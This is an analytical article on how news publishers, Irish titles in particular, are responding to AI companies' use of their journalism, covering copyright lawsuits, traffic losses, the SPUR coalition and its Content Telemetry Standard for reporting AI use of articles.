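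The US government supports OpenAI, and its Justice Department argued in September that the public benefit of training outweighs any competitive harm to publishers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither side. It accepts that training was probably fair use but argues that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. Advocate General Szpunar drew a similar line in Europe. If Stein does too, publishers will find it hard to charge for training in the United States but will keep a claim over live articles, which AI companies increasingly pay for.

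Stein had not ruled by early November. If he leaves important questions to a jury, the trial could take place in 2027, and the losing side would probably appeal.

*400 newspapers sue OpenAI and Microsoft over AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that nearly 400 local newspapers sued the two companies in June 2026. The Seattle Times and Newsday followed in September. On 8 October, USA Today's parent company sued OpenAI over the alleged use of reporting from 19 publications (Goodman and Sonka, 2026, *USA Today network, including Courier Journal, sue OpenAI*). American law generally gives copyright owners three years to sue, which may partly explain why so many publishers sued within a few months.

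USA Today's parent company also has licences with Perplexity, Microsoft and Meta. A lawsuit against one AI company can protect the price of licences with the others, because a company that pays for articles will not want to keep paying if its competitors get them for free.

CNN sued Perplexity in May 2026 after the two failed to agree on a licence. Perplexity replied, "You can't copyright facts." That principle is also the weak point of a European claim over chatbot answers. Penske Media, the publisher of Variety and Rolling Stone, sued Google in September 2025 over the traffic and revenue it says it has lost to AI Overviews.

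### How much traffic AI answers have taken

Visits from Google's unpaid search results to more than 2,500 websites fell by 33% worldwide between November 2024 and November 2025, according to Chartbeat, which measures audiences for publishers. The Reuters Institute cited the figure in a report, according to The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026).

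This compares totals at two dates, so it shows that the sites lost visits but not why. The first date coincides with an American presidential election, when interest in news was unusually high, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. Changes to Google's rankings may also have contributed. Some people now ask ChatGPT instead of searching Google, which is an effect of AI but not of Google's summaries.

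Studies of individual searches come closer to measuring the effect of AI summaries. The Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of Google searches that showed an AI summary and in 15% of those that did not. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of the searches that showed one. But the summaries may not account for the whole difference, because Google tends to show them for questions, and people could often find a simple answer on the results page even before AI.

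In other studies, clicks were 34.5% to 54.6% lower when an AI Overview appeared, according to PPC Land's *Google tests AI article summaries for select publishers amid traffic concerns*. GrowthSRC Media, a marketing firm, found that the share of searchers who click on the top result fell from 28% to 19% as Google expanded AI Overviews (MediaPost's *Google Seeks News Publishers For AI Initiative*). Like Chartbeat's, this comparison is over time and has the same weakness.

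A rough calculation suggests that AI Overviews do not explain the whole 33% fall. According to Penske's lawsuit, about 20% of the Google results that link to its sites contain an Overview. If each Overview removes 34.5% to 54.6% of the clicks, Penske would lose 7% to 11% of its search visits. Overviews would have to appear on at least 60% of results to cause a 33% fall by themselves. Penske may not be typical, and the share has probably risen since it sued, but 60% is three times the figure in its lawsuit.

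Google rejects the complaint. It says that it sends billions of clicks to websites every day and that AI Overviews send visitors to a wider range of sites. Both statements could be true even if newspapers are losing readers, because they cover all websites, including forums and shops. Google could settle much of the argument by publishing the number of clicks that news sites receive from searches with and without an AI summary.

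There appear to be no public figures for Irish news sites. Google introduced AI Overviews in Ireland in March 2025, several months into the period Chartbeat measured, so the worldwide figure may overstate the Irish loss during that year. The Irish titles could check this against their own records and publish the result, which would be better evidence for their campaign than Bourke's general figure about people who use AI search.

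### Bargaining from a small market

Negotiating a licence takes lawyers and managers about as long for a small archive as for a large one. If it cost a publisher €100,000 in fees and staff time, that would be half of the first year's income under the optimistic €200,000 estimate. A small publisher may not even get to negotiate. Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive who advises Mediahuis, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one licence per country, usually with the largest publisher. In Ireland that would be Mediahuis, which is not on NewsBrands Ireland's list of members. The company's chief executive said in 2024 that it was considering a licence with OpenAI and might also take legal action, according to Business Post's *Irish Independent publisher mulls licensing deal with ChatGPT owner*. The company seems to have done neither.

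Suing costs far more. The New York Times Company reported spending $10.8 million on its AI litigation in 2024. An Irish newspaper could sue in the United States, but it might gain little. American law allows fixed damages for each work, without proof of loss, only if the owner registered the work with the US Copyright Office in time. A newspaper that never registered its articles would have to prove its loss, which may be very small for the training of one model.

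An AI company loses little by doing without any one Irish publisher. The newspaper is the only source for the modular homes story on the morning it appears, but by lunchtime RTÉ and two other websites have reported the €4 million, and a chatbot can take the facts from them. The AI company may also be able to buy the original article from someone else. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, puts the business of reselling scraped content at an estimated $1 billion, very little of which reaches newsrooms.

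The AI companies can afford to pay. The Irish Times calculated that the $50 million a year Meta pays News Corp is about 0.08% of what Meta spends on the infrastructure that will use the content. But the companies have little reason to pay a publisher they can easily replace. If every Irish publisher withheld its work at once, however, chatbots would give noticeably worse answers about Irish courts and county councils.

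But each publisher has a reason to make its own deal. Google has been offering most major British news publishers confidential deals that cover training, grounding and AI Mode, and an industry source compared the offers to the prisoner's dilemma (Ponsford, 2026, *The prisoner's dilemma*). If one newspaper signs and its rival refuses, the one that signs gets cash and a little traffic, and the rival gets neither. Signing is therefore safer whatever the rival does, even if both could have got a better price by holding out together. Google has also reportedly told some publishers that they will lose existing fees unless they share content for AI training (PYMNTS, *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training*).

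The comparison assumes that Google would improve its offer if every publisher refused, but in a small country it might not. In June 2026, Google began testing a way for publishers to leave AI Overviews and stay in ordinary search results, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI* (2026). This removes one of the main penalties for refusing. But an Irish newspaper that opts out alone probably won't get its readers back, because Google can write the summary from other sites.

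Danish publishers have gone furthest in acting together. Their collective organisation, DPCMO, negotiates for almost all of the country's news industry, in a market slightly bigger than Ireland's. It has interim agreements with Google and other search engines for the snippets in search results, but none with OpenAI. DPCMO says OpenAI declined to negotiate seriously and then refused to talk to a mediator appointed by the Danish government. DPCMO took OpenAI to court in February 2026. OpenAI tends to offer a single licence in each country, and the largest Danish publisher may have given up that licence by staying with the group.

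Irish publishers would probably find it even harder than Danish publishers to bargain with OpenAI. OpenAI has few other sources of news in Danish, but British and American media cover Ireland's biggest stories in English. Together, Irish publishers might withhold most local reporting, but that may not be enough to make a company of OpenAI's size negotiate.

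## February to November 2026: how the coalition was founded, grew and is run

SPUR's members cooperate more loosely than the Danish publishers do. They develop technical standards together, but each makes its own deals with AI companies. Five British news organisations launched the coalition in February 2026, and by October it had more than 80 members in over 20 countries. Many members are trade bodies, like NewsBrands Ireland, rather than publishers.

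### The launch in February

In June 2025 Jon Slade, chief executive of the Financial Times (FT), suggested at a media conference that a "kind of NATO for news" would help the industry. He said publishers were spending more every year "in just trying to hold stuff back", and he saw a good case for working together.

The FT, the BBC, The Guardian, The Telegraph and Sky News launched SPUR on 26 February 2026 (Tobitt, 2026, *UK news giants form ‘NATO for news’ group to control AI scraping*). In an open letter, their chief executives invited publishers around the world to join. They complained that AI developers had scraped their reporting and archives without any common standards for permission or payment, and that the public could not see how AI answers were made. They wanted AI companies to have convenient, legal access to journalism, while publishers kept control of it and received "fair value".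 They also planned to work with policymakers on regulation.

The Guardian and the FT already had licences with OpenAI and were among the few publishers that Google paid for AI display rights. The BBC and The Telegraph had no AI deals. Douglas McCabe, The Guardian's chief strategy officer, later stressed that the founders were "organisations that can get deals", which makes it harder to dismiss SPUR as a group of publishers that can't get paid. David Buttle, a consultant who co-founded SPUR and leads much of its work, was heavily involved in the FT's deal with OpenAI. He told Ulrike Langer, who writes a newsletter about AI in the media, that such agreements were not built around data on how AI companies use the content.

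Other publishers were more cautious. Piers North, who runs Reach, told his staff in March that the company was talking to SPUR and to similar American groups but had to find "the right fit". Reach, which owns five of the titles on NewsBrands Ireland's list, was not among the new members SPUR announced in June.

A non-executive director of The Guardian's parent company welcomed the launch in CJR's *To Survive the AI Age, Publishers Are Finally Working Together* (2026), but asked which American publishers SPUR should accept. The Washington Post, for example, belongs to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, who has made part of his fortune from AI. Such an owner might prefer weak standards. SPUR's published rule does not address this, since membership is open to any organisation whose main activity is original journalism.

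### Growth from May to November

Mediahuis joined on 11 May as the sixth founding member and the first from outside Britain (Tobitt, 2026, *Mediahuis joins ‘NATO for news’ AI licensing group SPUR*). In the SPUR Coalition's announcement, Mediahuis's chief executive, Gert Ysebaert, called this "a defining moment for European publishers". Mediahuis has newspapers in several EU countries, where publishers hold the press publishers' right that Britain lacks. It also owns the Irish Independent, so an Irish newspaper's owner had a say in SPUR's decisions six months before NewsBrands Ireland joined the coalition.

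The first large expansion came on 3 June at the World News Media Congress in Marseille. SPUR announced 30 new members, for a total of 36, according to *The SPUR Coalition welcomes 30 new members in a major international expansion* (2026), published by the Association of Online Publishers (AOP). Seven were Canadian media organisations, and others came from countries including Switzerland, Finland, Austria and the Netherlands. Thirteen were trade bodies or similar groups, such as the European Publishers Council. Paul Deegan, head of the trade body News Media Canada, encouraged other national associations to follow.

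The French group CMA Media joined in Marseille as a founding member. Its deputy chief executive, Jean-Christophe Tortora, called for a "new deal" with technology platforms and public authorities. He also urged President Emmanuel Macron to raise the publishers' concerns at that month's G7 summit in France, according to Arab News' *Western media join forces to confront AI challenges*. SPUR's main work is technical, but a member willing to lobby a head of state can help it politically.

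In July the Associated Press (AP) became the first founding member from the United States, where most of the large AI companies are based. AP's main business is selling news to other organisations, and Ysebaert said its experience would strengthen SPUR's work on standards (InPublishing's *The Associated Press joins the SPUR Coalition as founding member*). Langer considers AP's decision a strong endorsement, and it is at least better evidence than another trade body's support, because AP pays a founder's fee and knows the licensing market well.

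SPUR had almost 60 members by August and had held more than 150 meetings with publishers that might join, according to the Independent Media Association, a British group that belongs to SPUR. In October SPUR announced more than 40 further members, and The Straits Times put the new total at more than 80. The October announcement probably included publishers that had joined over the summer, since adding the newcomers to the August figure would give about 100, while adding them to AP and the 37 members of mid-June gives about 80.

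The New York Times, Agence France-Presse, The Economist and The Atlantic joined in October. Rebecca Grossman-Cohen, a New York Times executive, said the newspaper wanted protections for copyrighted content "that are not unilaterally set by tech platforms", Tobitt reported. The newspaper is suing OpenAI and also sells a licence to Amazon, so it has an interest in proving both what content AI companies have taken and what that content is worth.

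The October group also included much smaller publishers. Granger (2026), in *AI doesn't adhere to borders*, mentions Blog Preston, a local news site in the north of England, and the Independent Community News Network, which represents 120 small publishers. National associations from Japan and Brazil joined too. If NewsBrands Ireland did join SPUR, its membership was not unusual, because by then it was common for national trade bodies to be members.

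Owen reported DMGT's arrival on the board on 18 November, nine days before the news about NewsBrands Ireland.

### Who pays and who decides

SPUR has four classes of member. "Founding" refers to a class rather than a date, which is why AP could become a founding member five months after the launch. The numbers in this table come from counting the names in the June announcement and adding the existing founders:

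| Class | Who joins | Fee | Members in June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founding | Publishers and broadcasters that want a seat on the board | Higher than for other members | 7 |
| Standard | Other publishers and broadcasters | Amount not public | 14 |
| Affiliate | Trade bodies and similar groups | Amount not public | 13 |
| Associate | Smaller organisations, or those that want to show support without a full commitment | Nominal | 3 |

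The total is 37, one more than in the press release but the same as on the SPUR Coalition's website later that month. More than a third were affiliates. The total is a poor measure of how much journalism SPUR's members own, because a trade body with hundreds of members counts once and owns none of their articles.

The founders sit on the board and pay higher fees, according to *AI licensing coalition SPUR in huge expansion* (Tobitt, 2026). SPUR does not appear to have published the fee amounts or its voting rules, so it is unclear whether the other classes can vote. An affiliate can presumably comment on a draft standard, but anyone could do that during the public consultation in June and July.

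Owen lists eight board members: the five original founders, Mediahuis, AP and DMGT. The list leaves out CMA Media, probably by mistake, because Tobitt still listed the company as a founder in October. If CMA Media kept its seat, six of the nine board members are British. Mediahuis and DMGT both publish Irish titles, but the Irish Times Group, the Business Post and the Irish Farmers Journal have no owner on the board. Unless they join SPUR separately, a trade body's affiliation may be their only way into its discussions.

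The founders paid all of SPUR's costs at first, and other members now pay fees too. The Straits Times reported in October that all of SPUR's funding came from members. Member funding protects SPUR from the suspicion that an AI company is paying for a standard that suits it. But it also gives a strong position to the large publishers that pay most, and their needs differ from a small newspaper's. The FT, for example, may want a standard that helps it negotiate a better contract, while a small newspaper may need one that works without lawyers or software developers.

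SPUR has called itself a non-profit coalition since its first months, but in August it was still working on the legal framework for a non-profit organisation owned by the industry. There seems to have been no public confirmation since then that the organisation has been legally established. A group without a legal entity generally can't sign contracts or own the rights in a standard in its own name, so a member or consultant has to do so for it. This matters more as SPUR asks AI companies to build its standard into their systems, because they will want to know who controls later versions.

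### What a trade body's own members gain

The European Alliance of News Agencies (EANA) became an affiliate of SPUR in August, but its member agencies apparently still have to join separately. News Media Coalition's *EANA joins the SPUR Coalition as affiliate member* describes their benefit as access to membership at a reduced rate.

The Canadian memberships also suggest that a trade body's affiliation does not give its members the same benefits as standard membership. The Globe and Mail, Postmedia and five other Canadian organisations became standard members on the day their trade body, News Media Canada, became an affiliate. They would have had little reason to pay for membership if its affiliation had given them those benefits.

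EANA also expects its agencies to have a voice in setting standards. Granger goes further, writing that the community network's 120 publishers are now represented in discussions with AI companies. That is true only in a limited sense, because SPUR talks to AI companies about standards and does not negotiate payments. A small publisher might persuade SPUR, through its trade body, to make the reporting format simple enough for a newsroom without a software team, but it could not ask SPUR to get it a licence.

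Full members also get some practical help. SPUR has tested publishers' defences against scrapers and crawlers and planned to share a report on the results with its members.

### No collective licence and no common price

SPUR describes its work as "developing recommended standards and defining best practice". It does not set prices. The NATO comparison is misleading because SPUR's members, unlike NATO's, have not promised to defend one another. If OpenAI offered The Guardian a better contract in return for more of its archive, The Guardian could sign it without asking the other members.

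SPUR does intend to take a view on how AI companies should pay, such as each time a crawler fetches an article or each time a system uses it in an answer. Suppose a chatbot's operator fetches the modular homes story once, stores a copy and uses it in a thousand answers. The newspaper earns one cent if the rate is one cent per fetch, and €10 if it is one cent per use. Buttle favours payment per use because AI companies increasingly rely on stored copies. He compares a use to an impression in online advertising, where advertisers pay each time somebody sees an advertisement. SPUR hopes to influence the marketplaces in which Microsoft and Amazon plan to buy content.

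McCabe told the Marseille congress that SPUR left licensing to its members because collective licensing "frankly will minimise the outcome", whereas SPUR wanted to maximise it "for everyone". The argument is plausible for The Guardian, which could lose money if it had to share a common fee with hundreds of weaker titles. But it is much less plausible for a small Irish newspaper with no licensing offers, since even a poor collective licence would earn it more than it gets now.

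Publishers that want a collective licence can look instead to the RSL Collective, a non-profit organisation connected with the RSL standard. It plans to offer AI companies all its members' content for a single price, though publishers would be able to withdraw particular articles or refuse particular AI companies. The licence was not yet active when the Reuters Institute described it in 2026. RSL co-founder Doug Leeds counts about 1,500 media organisations as members of the collective, including AP and The Guardian, but Tobitt gives almost the same number for organisations that have only endorsed the technology. It is therefore uncertain whether The Guardian has signed up for the kind of licensing that McCabe rejects.

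Competition law makes any approach other than SPUR's riskier, though SPUR does not seem to have given this as a reason for its approach. EU law prohibits agreements between competitors that fix prices "or any other trading conditions", and Irish and British law contain similar rules. News publishers compete for readers and advertisers, and to sell their archives. If they agreed on a minimum price for licensing an archive, or agreed to refuse to deal with OpenAI until it paid more, a regulator could treat them as a cartel. In the EU, fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

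The prohibition also covers decisions by trade associations. NewsBrands Ireland could therefore breach it by recommending a price to its members, even if none of them had agreed to charge it. Publishers that told one another what AI companies had offered them would also risk breaching it, because rivals can use such information to coordinate their prices without a formal agreement.

Technical standards are much safer. The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors are generally favourable to a standard if anyone affected can help set it, the process is transparent, adoption is voluntary, and the standard is available on fair terms. SPUR's public consultation and its description of its standards as "recommended" fit these conditions well. Its view on pricing structures is riskier. SPUR can probably argue in public that payment for use is fairer than payment for crawling,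 but if its members agreed to reject every contract that paid per crawl, they would be fixing a trading condition.

This does not rule out collective licensing. Authors and musicians have licensed their work collectively for decades, and a 2014 EU directive regulates the organisations that do this for them. A joint licence can be lawful because it saves users thousands of separate negotiations, especially if members remain free to license their work themselves. The Danish publishers' organisation shows that news publishers can license collectively too. Competition law alone therefore cannot explain SPUR's choice, and McCabe's commercial argument was probably at least as important to the founders.

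But the choice has a drawback. Google's separate offers create a prisoner's dilemma that publishers could escape if they bound themselves to refuse together. SPUR cannot ask them to do that, so it can only help them bargain separately with better information.

### Le Monde's objection and Buttle's reply

Louis Dreyfus, chief executive of Le Monde, explained his doubts about SPUR at the Marseille congress, on the day of the expansion. His newspaper has licences with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta that guarantee it minimum payments. Dreyfus asked how SPUR could help a publisher that already dealt directly with AI companies and expected to sign more deals that year. He did not want to "be on the passenger seat and pay fees". He also thought acting collectively could make a publisher "less agile, less powerful", because members feel less responsible for the result.

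Buttle, who debated this with Dreyfus on stage in Marseille, told Langer that OpenAI was paying Le Monde to avoid a possible lawsuit. In that case, the payment could shrink at the next renewal if judges side with AI companies. It would also help explain why Irish publishers, who have not sued anyone, have no licences. But the money is just as useful to Le Monde whatever OpenAI's motive. And Perplexity's licence covers the use of articles in answers, so Perplexity, at least, is paying for more than protection from a lawsuit.

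Buttle also said that AI companies would use Le Monde's content whether or not it signed, and that a licence "gives the illusion of control". This is too strong, because Le Monde's agreement with Perplexity excludes training, and the newspaper could sue for breach of contract if Perplexity trained on its content anyway. But without records from inside Perplexity's systems, Le Monde has to trust the company to keep its promise. SPUR's reporting standard could help, but only if AI companies adopt it, and in July none of the leading developers had committed to it.

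Buttle's last point was that publishers can join SPUR and still have deals with AI companies. The Guardian and the FT have kept theirs with OpenAI while running SPUR. But Dreyfus had asked whether membership would improve a publisher's deal, and no member seems to have shown that yet.

Dreyfus's case is even stronger because SPUR's standards are open, so Le Monde could demand SPUR's reporting format in its next contract without ever having paid a fee. But if every large publisher waited for others to pay, there would be no standard to demand. Dreyfus could also have more say by joining as a founder, as CMA Media did, although that would cost Le Monde more.

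A newspaper with a guaranteed payment can also be underpaid without knowing it. Suppose it receives a fixed €200,000 a year and a fair price would be one cent per use. The fee covers 20 million uses. If the chatbot uses its articles 40 million times, the newspaper is underpaid by €200,000. If the chatbot uses them only 5 million times, the newspaper is overpaid and might prefer not to draw attention to it. But the AI company already has the count and will use it when the contract ends, so the newspaper gains nothing by not knowing it.

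Dreyfus is mostly right about a large publisher with several years of guaranteed income. Better data benefits it little until its contract comes up for renewal, when Buttle's argument becomes much stronger. Buttle is right from the start about publishers paid by use. Reach's income from Amazon, for example, depends on how often Amazon uses its articles, and a common way of counting would make that income easier to check and to compare with other offers.

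Most Irish publishers have no licence to protect or improve. They risk little by joining as associates for a nominal fee or relying on NewsBrands Ireland's affiliation, but they shouldn't budget for any income from either. Cosmin Ene, an advocate of payment for use, told Langer in July that he expected no meaningful revenue for 12 to 24 months. Buttle would not give a forecast, but he thinks an American court ruling against the unlicensed use of live articles in AI answers would do the most to speed this up, because buying licences would then be cheaper for AI companies than risking lawsuits.

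## June to October 2026: how the standard for reporting AI use of content works

Payment per use requires a count of the uses, which only the AI companies can provide so far. Under SPUR's Content Telemetry Standard, they would send these counts to publishers in a common format. The standard divides the use of an article into five events: an AI system retrieves the article, grounds an answer in it, cites it and presents it to the user, who may then engage with it.

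SPUR published a draft of the standard on the code-sharing site GitHub on 12 June 2026, and version 1.0 on 2 October. Adoption is voluntary. The standard does not set a price for any event, and none of the five events records training. If a crawler collected the modular homes story for a training set, the newspaper might receive a report that the crawler had fetched it, but nothing about what happened to it afterwards.

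### From OpenAttribution to version 1.0

The standard grew out of the work of OpenAttribution, a non-profit that develops open standards for tracking how AI systems use online content. OpenAttribution also works for shops and brands, and many of its sample messages are about a review of headphones. Its *Specifications* describes an early version of the standard that could follow a shopper from the pages a chatbot had read to the checkout. The chatbot's operator would report when the chatbot fetched or cited a page, when the user clicked on something and when she bought the headphones.

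This suits a shop, which can measure the result in sales, but it suits a newspaper less well because many people who get news from a chatbot never click on anything. The newspaper needs to know whether the chatbot used its article to write the answer. OpenAttribution's *Changelog* (2026) shows that grounding became a separate stage in May 2026.

SPUR's draft followed in June and used the same events and much the same vocabulary. OpenAttribution and SPUR now both build on the Content Telemetry Standard, and each adds a profile, a set of extra rules for a particular group of users. OpenAttribution's profile is for online shopping, and SPUR's is for publishers.

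SPUR first asked for comments by 10 July, Tobitt reported, but later extended the deadline by two weeks. By August the comments had led to stronger privacy protections and "more vendor-neutral reporting", according to the Independent Media Association's *SPUR expands global publisher coalition as work accelerates on AI standards*. Vendor-neutral reporting doesn't tie anyone to one supplier's service. The technical names had already begun to become more neutral. For example, OpenAttribution's early documents put its initials in the label that AI systems attach to their requests, while later ones use the name of the standard. An AI company will probably find it easier to adopt a format that doesn't carry another organisation's name.

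Version 1.0 covers images, video and audio as well as text. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board*, lists this among the main changes since the draft. The wider coverage matters to newspapers because they also publish photographs and podcasts. Other revisions make the standard easier to combine with C2PA, a system that attaches a signed record of origin to a media file. That could help a newspaper show a photograph is its own after another website copies it, although websites often remove these records.

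The fourth event's name changed from "displayed" in the draft to "presented" in version 1.0, probably because a voice assistant can play a recording without displaying anything. Other technical names in OpenAttribution's documentation of the draft may also have changed.

### What triggers each event and who can report it

The standard uses "agent" for any AI system that retrieves content and answers questions with it, including an ordinary chatbot. It groups the events from one conversation into a session. Each message gives the type of event, the time, the web address of the content and the role of whoever is reporting. The draft has four roles: the publisher's own web server, the delivery network that sends out its pages, a content marketplace, and the agent.

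| Event | What triggers it | Who can report it | What else the message can contain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieved | Someone fetches the article for an AI system | Any of the four | The crawler's name and an identifier for the retrieval |
| Grounded | The agent loads the article into the material the model reads | The agent | How much text it loaded, and whether the text came from a stored copy |
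| Cited | The answer refers to the article | The agent | The form of the citation, its length and its prominence |
| Presented | The user is shown part of the article, for example in a box beside the answer | The agent | Details of what appeared |
| Engaged | The user clicks, expands, copies or shares | The agent, or sometimes a business that receives the click | The type of engagement |

An article does not have to pass through all five stages. An agent may fetch it and then ignore it, or use it in an answer without mentioning it.

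Retrieval is the only event a publisher can report without help from an AI company. The publisher's web server or delivery network recognises a crawler by the name the crawler gives and turns the visit into a message in the standard format. The publisher already has the visit in its log, but the standard format makes it easier to compare with the AI company's own report. OpenAttribution's *Know when AI uses your content* presents this as something publishers can do at once, and for most it is a sensible first step, though it misses crawlers that give a false name.

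If an AI company buys the article through a marketplace such as Microsoft's or Amazon's, the newspaper's server records nothing. In that case, OpenAttribution's *Reporting paths* assigns the reporting to the marketplace. The marketplace can report which article it supplied and on what terms, but it has no access to the conversation, so the agent has to report what happened next.

It is less clear how agents should report stored copies. Langer writes that a retrieval event occurs whether the agent takes an article from the publisher's site or from a copy it has stored. OpenAttribution's examples instead deal with stored copies at the grounding stage. A contract with payment per retrieval would need to specify which reading applies, because the two could produce very different bills.

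### Why grounding matters most for payment

OpenAttribution gives the example of an agent that fetches 30 articles to answer a question and loads only 3 of them. Suppose the AI company pays 30 cents for the sources of this answer. If it pays per retrieval, 30 publishers receive one cent each, although the agent did not use 27 of the articles. If it pays per grounding, the same 30 cents is split among the three publishers whose articles the agent loaded, and each receives ten cents.

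When an agent stores a copy, payment per retrieval can instead underpay, because it can miss every use after the first. The agent is supposed to send a grounding event in each session in which it uses the copy. The newspaper has no other way of getting this information.

Grounding is a better basis for payment than citation, so long as the AI company counts honestly. An agent can draw on an article throughout a conversation without crediting it, and an AI company that paid per citation could save money by citing less. A company that paid per grounding could save money by loading fewer articles, but its answers would probably get worse. Citations would be easier for outsiders to check, since they appear in the answer.

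OpenAttribution goes too far when it describes grounding as capturing "what actually influenced the response". Grounding shows only that the article was in the model's context. If the agent loads three reports of the same council meeting, the model may use only one of them, but all three publishers will still have a grounding event.

The number of groundings can also differ from the number of answers. In OpenAttribution's sample message, the grounding applies to the whole session, so a conversation with ten questions about the modular homes could produce one grounding event, the same as a conversation with one question. Publishers who want payment per answer would need contracts that say so.

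The sample message also gives the amount of text loaded, 4,200 tokens (words and fragments of words), or very roughly 3,000 English words. A contract could use this number to pay by length, but that would reward a long feature over a short scoop. The modular homes story, for example, was valuable because of a fact that fits in one sentence.

### Citation, presentation and engagement

A citation message can show whether the agent paraphrased the article, how long the passage was and whether the article was the main source. In OpenAttribution's example, the agent paraphrases a review in 85 tokens, or about 60 words.

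This could be useful in a legal dispute, because Advocate General Szpunar's test for infringement depends largely on how closely an answer follows the article's wording. A newspaper could examine the longest paraphrases and quotations first. It would still need the wording of the answers, which most reports would not include.

Presentation is a separate event because an agent can show part of an article, such as a headline and photograph in a sidebar, without referring to it in the answer. Tobitt describes this stage as the user seeing the content, but software can normally detect only that the content appeared on the screen, and the user may never have looked at it. Advertisers have long had the same difficulty counting impressions.

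Engagement includes clicking a link and copying or sharing the content. It can also include telling the agent to do something with it. Digiday's *WTF is SPUR’s publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?* adds expanding an answer and spending time reading it. A newspaper would learn very little from a total that combines these actions, because they differ a good deal in value. A click brings the newspaper a visitor who might subscribe, while a user who expands the answer stays with the chatbot.

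A newspaper's own records show clicks but may not show what led to them. The draft partly solves this with a click token, a short code that the agent adds to a link. OpenAttribution designed it mainly for shops and advertising networks. When a user follows the link, the business that receives the click can look up which pages the agent retrieved and cited in that session. The code lasts 90 days. The lookup works only if both the agent's operator and the owner of the cited content have allowed it, and both settings are off by default.

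### How much an AI company reports

The draft has three conformance levels, which describe how many of the events a company reports. At the retrieval level, it reports only that it fetched the content. At the grounding level, it also reports what it loaded into the model's input. At the attribution level, it reports the whole session, including citations, engagement and the outcome. OpenAttribution's *Glossary* calls these levels informational, meaning that companies use them to describe what they do and are not required to reach any particular level.

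Retrieval is the easiest use for a company to report, but reporting it gives a publisher the least new information. If an article is on the newspaper's own site, a retrieval report mostly confirms what the site's log already shows. A company that reports only retrieval could therefore truthfully say it supports the standard without the newspaper knowing whether its work was used in an answer.

Privacy levels are separate, and determine how much a report reveals about the conversation. Suppose a user writes that she has been on the council's housing list since 2019 and asks why the modular homes are empty:

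| Privacy level | What the newspaper could learn |
| --- | --- |
| Full | Her question and the chatbot's answer, word for word |
| Summary | A description, such as "user asked about empty council homes" |
| Intent | A general category, such as "local news" |
| Minimal | Only which content the agent used |

At the minimal level, the newspaper learns that the agent used its story but not whether the answer gave the €4 million figure correctly. Only the full level would let it check. But the user told a chatbot about her housing problem and presumably did not expect a newspaper to read about it. Sending the whole conversation would also be hard to justify under EU data protection law unless she had agreed to it.

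The company sending the report chooses the privacy level, and most will probably choose a low one. Newspapers lose something as a result, but counting uses does not require the text of anyone's question. A publisher worried about mistakes can ask the chatbot test questions, but it will see only a small sample of the answers that way.

### Linking two reports of one retrieval

When a cooperative agent fetches an article, the newspaper's delivery network and the agent may both report it. If they do, adding up the reports counts the same retrieval twice.

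To prevent this, the agent creates a new identifier for each retrieval and sends it to the newspaper's server with its page request. The delivery network and the agent both include the identifier in their reports. If the identifier and the web address both match, the system that collects the reports treats them as two accounts of one retrieval. The identifier contains nothing about the user.

The matching also gives the newspaper some evidence for questioning an AI company's report. If the newspaper's network recorded 500 visits with identifiers from the company's agent and the company reported only 450 of them, the newspaper can ask about the other 50. If the agent doesn't send an identifier, the newspaper still has its own record of the visit but cannot reliably match it with anything. It also cannot use this method to check groundings, citations or anything else that happens inside the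 AI company's systems.

### Where the reports go

The publisher puts a small file, called a manifest, at a fixed address on its website, much as it does with robots.txt. The manifest identifies the publisher and gives the address of the system to which agents send their reports. It can also include contact details, links to the publisher's policies and cryptographic keys for checking signatures. An agent can keep a copy of the manifest for an hour or more, so it does not have to fetch it with every article.

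OpenAttribution runs a collecting system free of charge, so a small newspaper doesn't have to run its own. It also offers a plugin for WordPress, the software behind many smaller news sites. A publisher that wants to keep its data on its own computers can install the same software there, because OpenAttribution has released it under an open-source licence. Both options cost little, which matters to titles that have no budget for a system that may receive very few reports at first.

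In OpenAttribution's design, companies that run agents can also publish manifests, stating who operates each agent and which content licences it holds. A newspaper could check the manifest before sending an article and refuse an agent that had no licence. The check would work only if operators identified themselves honestly.

The SPUR Coalition's own rules are stricter than the basic standard. Its *SPUR Content Telemetry Profile*, which it published as a preview with the June draft, has a single grade, "Compliant". To earn it, a company must report each event separately, in real time, to an address the publisher has chosen.

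Each of these requirements addresses a weakness in the reports AI companies might otherwise offer. A monthly total cannot be broken down by article or compared with individual visits in a log. With real-time reports, a newspaper could see on budget night which of its stories chatbots were using. A newspaper that receives the data in its own system can keep it, analyse it and compare one AI company's figures with another's. In Google's contribution pilot, by contrast, publishers see only a monthly sum on Google's own dashboard.

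SPUR's profile allows an intermediary to collect an agent's reports and pass on to each publisher only those about its own content. Otherwise, when an answer draws on articles from several publishers, a report of the whole session would show each of them what the agent had taken from its competitors.

Under the profile, a company can qualify as "Compliant" at any conformance level, including the lowest, so it could send prompt, detailed reports of every retrieval without ever reporting grounding. SPUR may have wanted to make the grade easy to reach so that companies would start reporting. But a publisher might reasonably expect more from a "Compliant" company, and it will have to ask for grounding reports in a licence.

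### How a licence can require reports

The manifest specifies where an agent should send reports but can't oblige it to send any. A licence can require reports as a condition of using the content.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is one way to do this. A publisher's robots.txt file can direct crawlers to its RSL terms, which can include a "reporting" element that refers to SPUR's profile. The element gives the address for the reports and the lowest acceptable conformance level. It can also set a minimum for the privacy level, which means the company must disclose at least as much as that level requires.

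In its sample, SPUR asks for the grounding level with minimal detail about the conversation. That seems a good starting point for most newspapers, because they would be asking for the figure that matters most for payment, and an AI company could not object that it would have to hand over its users' questions.

If the Irish daily put these terms on its website and an AI company accepted them, the company would have to report each time its agent grounded an answer in one of the daily's articles. If the company used the articles without reporting it, it would breach its licence, and the newspaper could end the licence or sue. Without the reporting condition, the newspaper could only complain that the company had ignored a voluntary standard.

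But RSL terms are only an offer, and an operator whose crawler fetches a page without reading them has probably not agreed to anything. The operator may still be infringing copyright, but it does not owe the newspaper a report.

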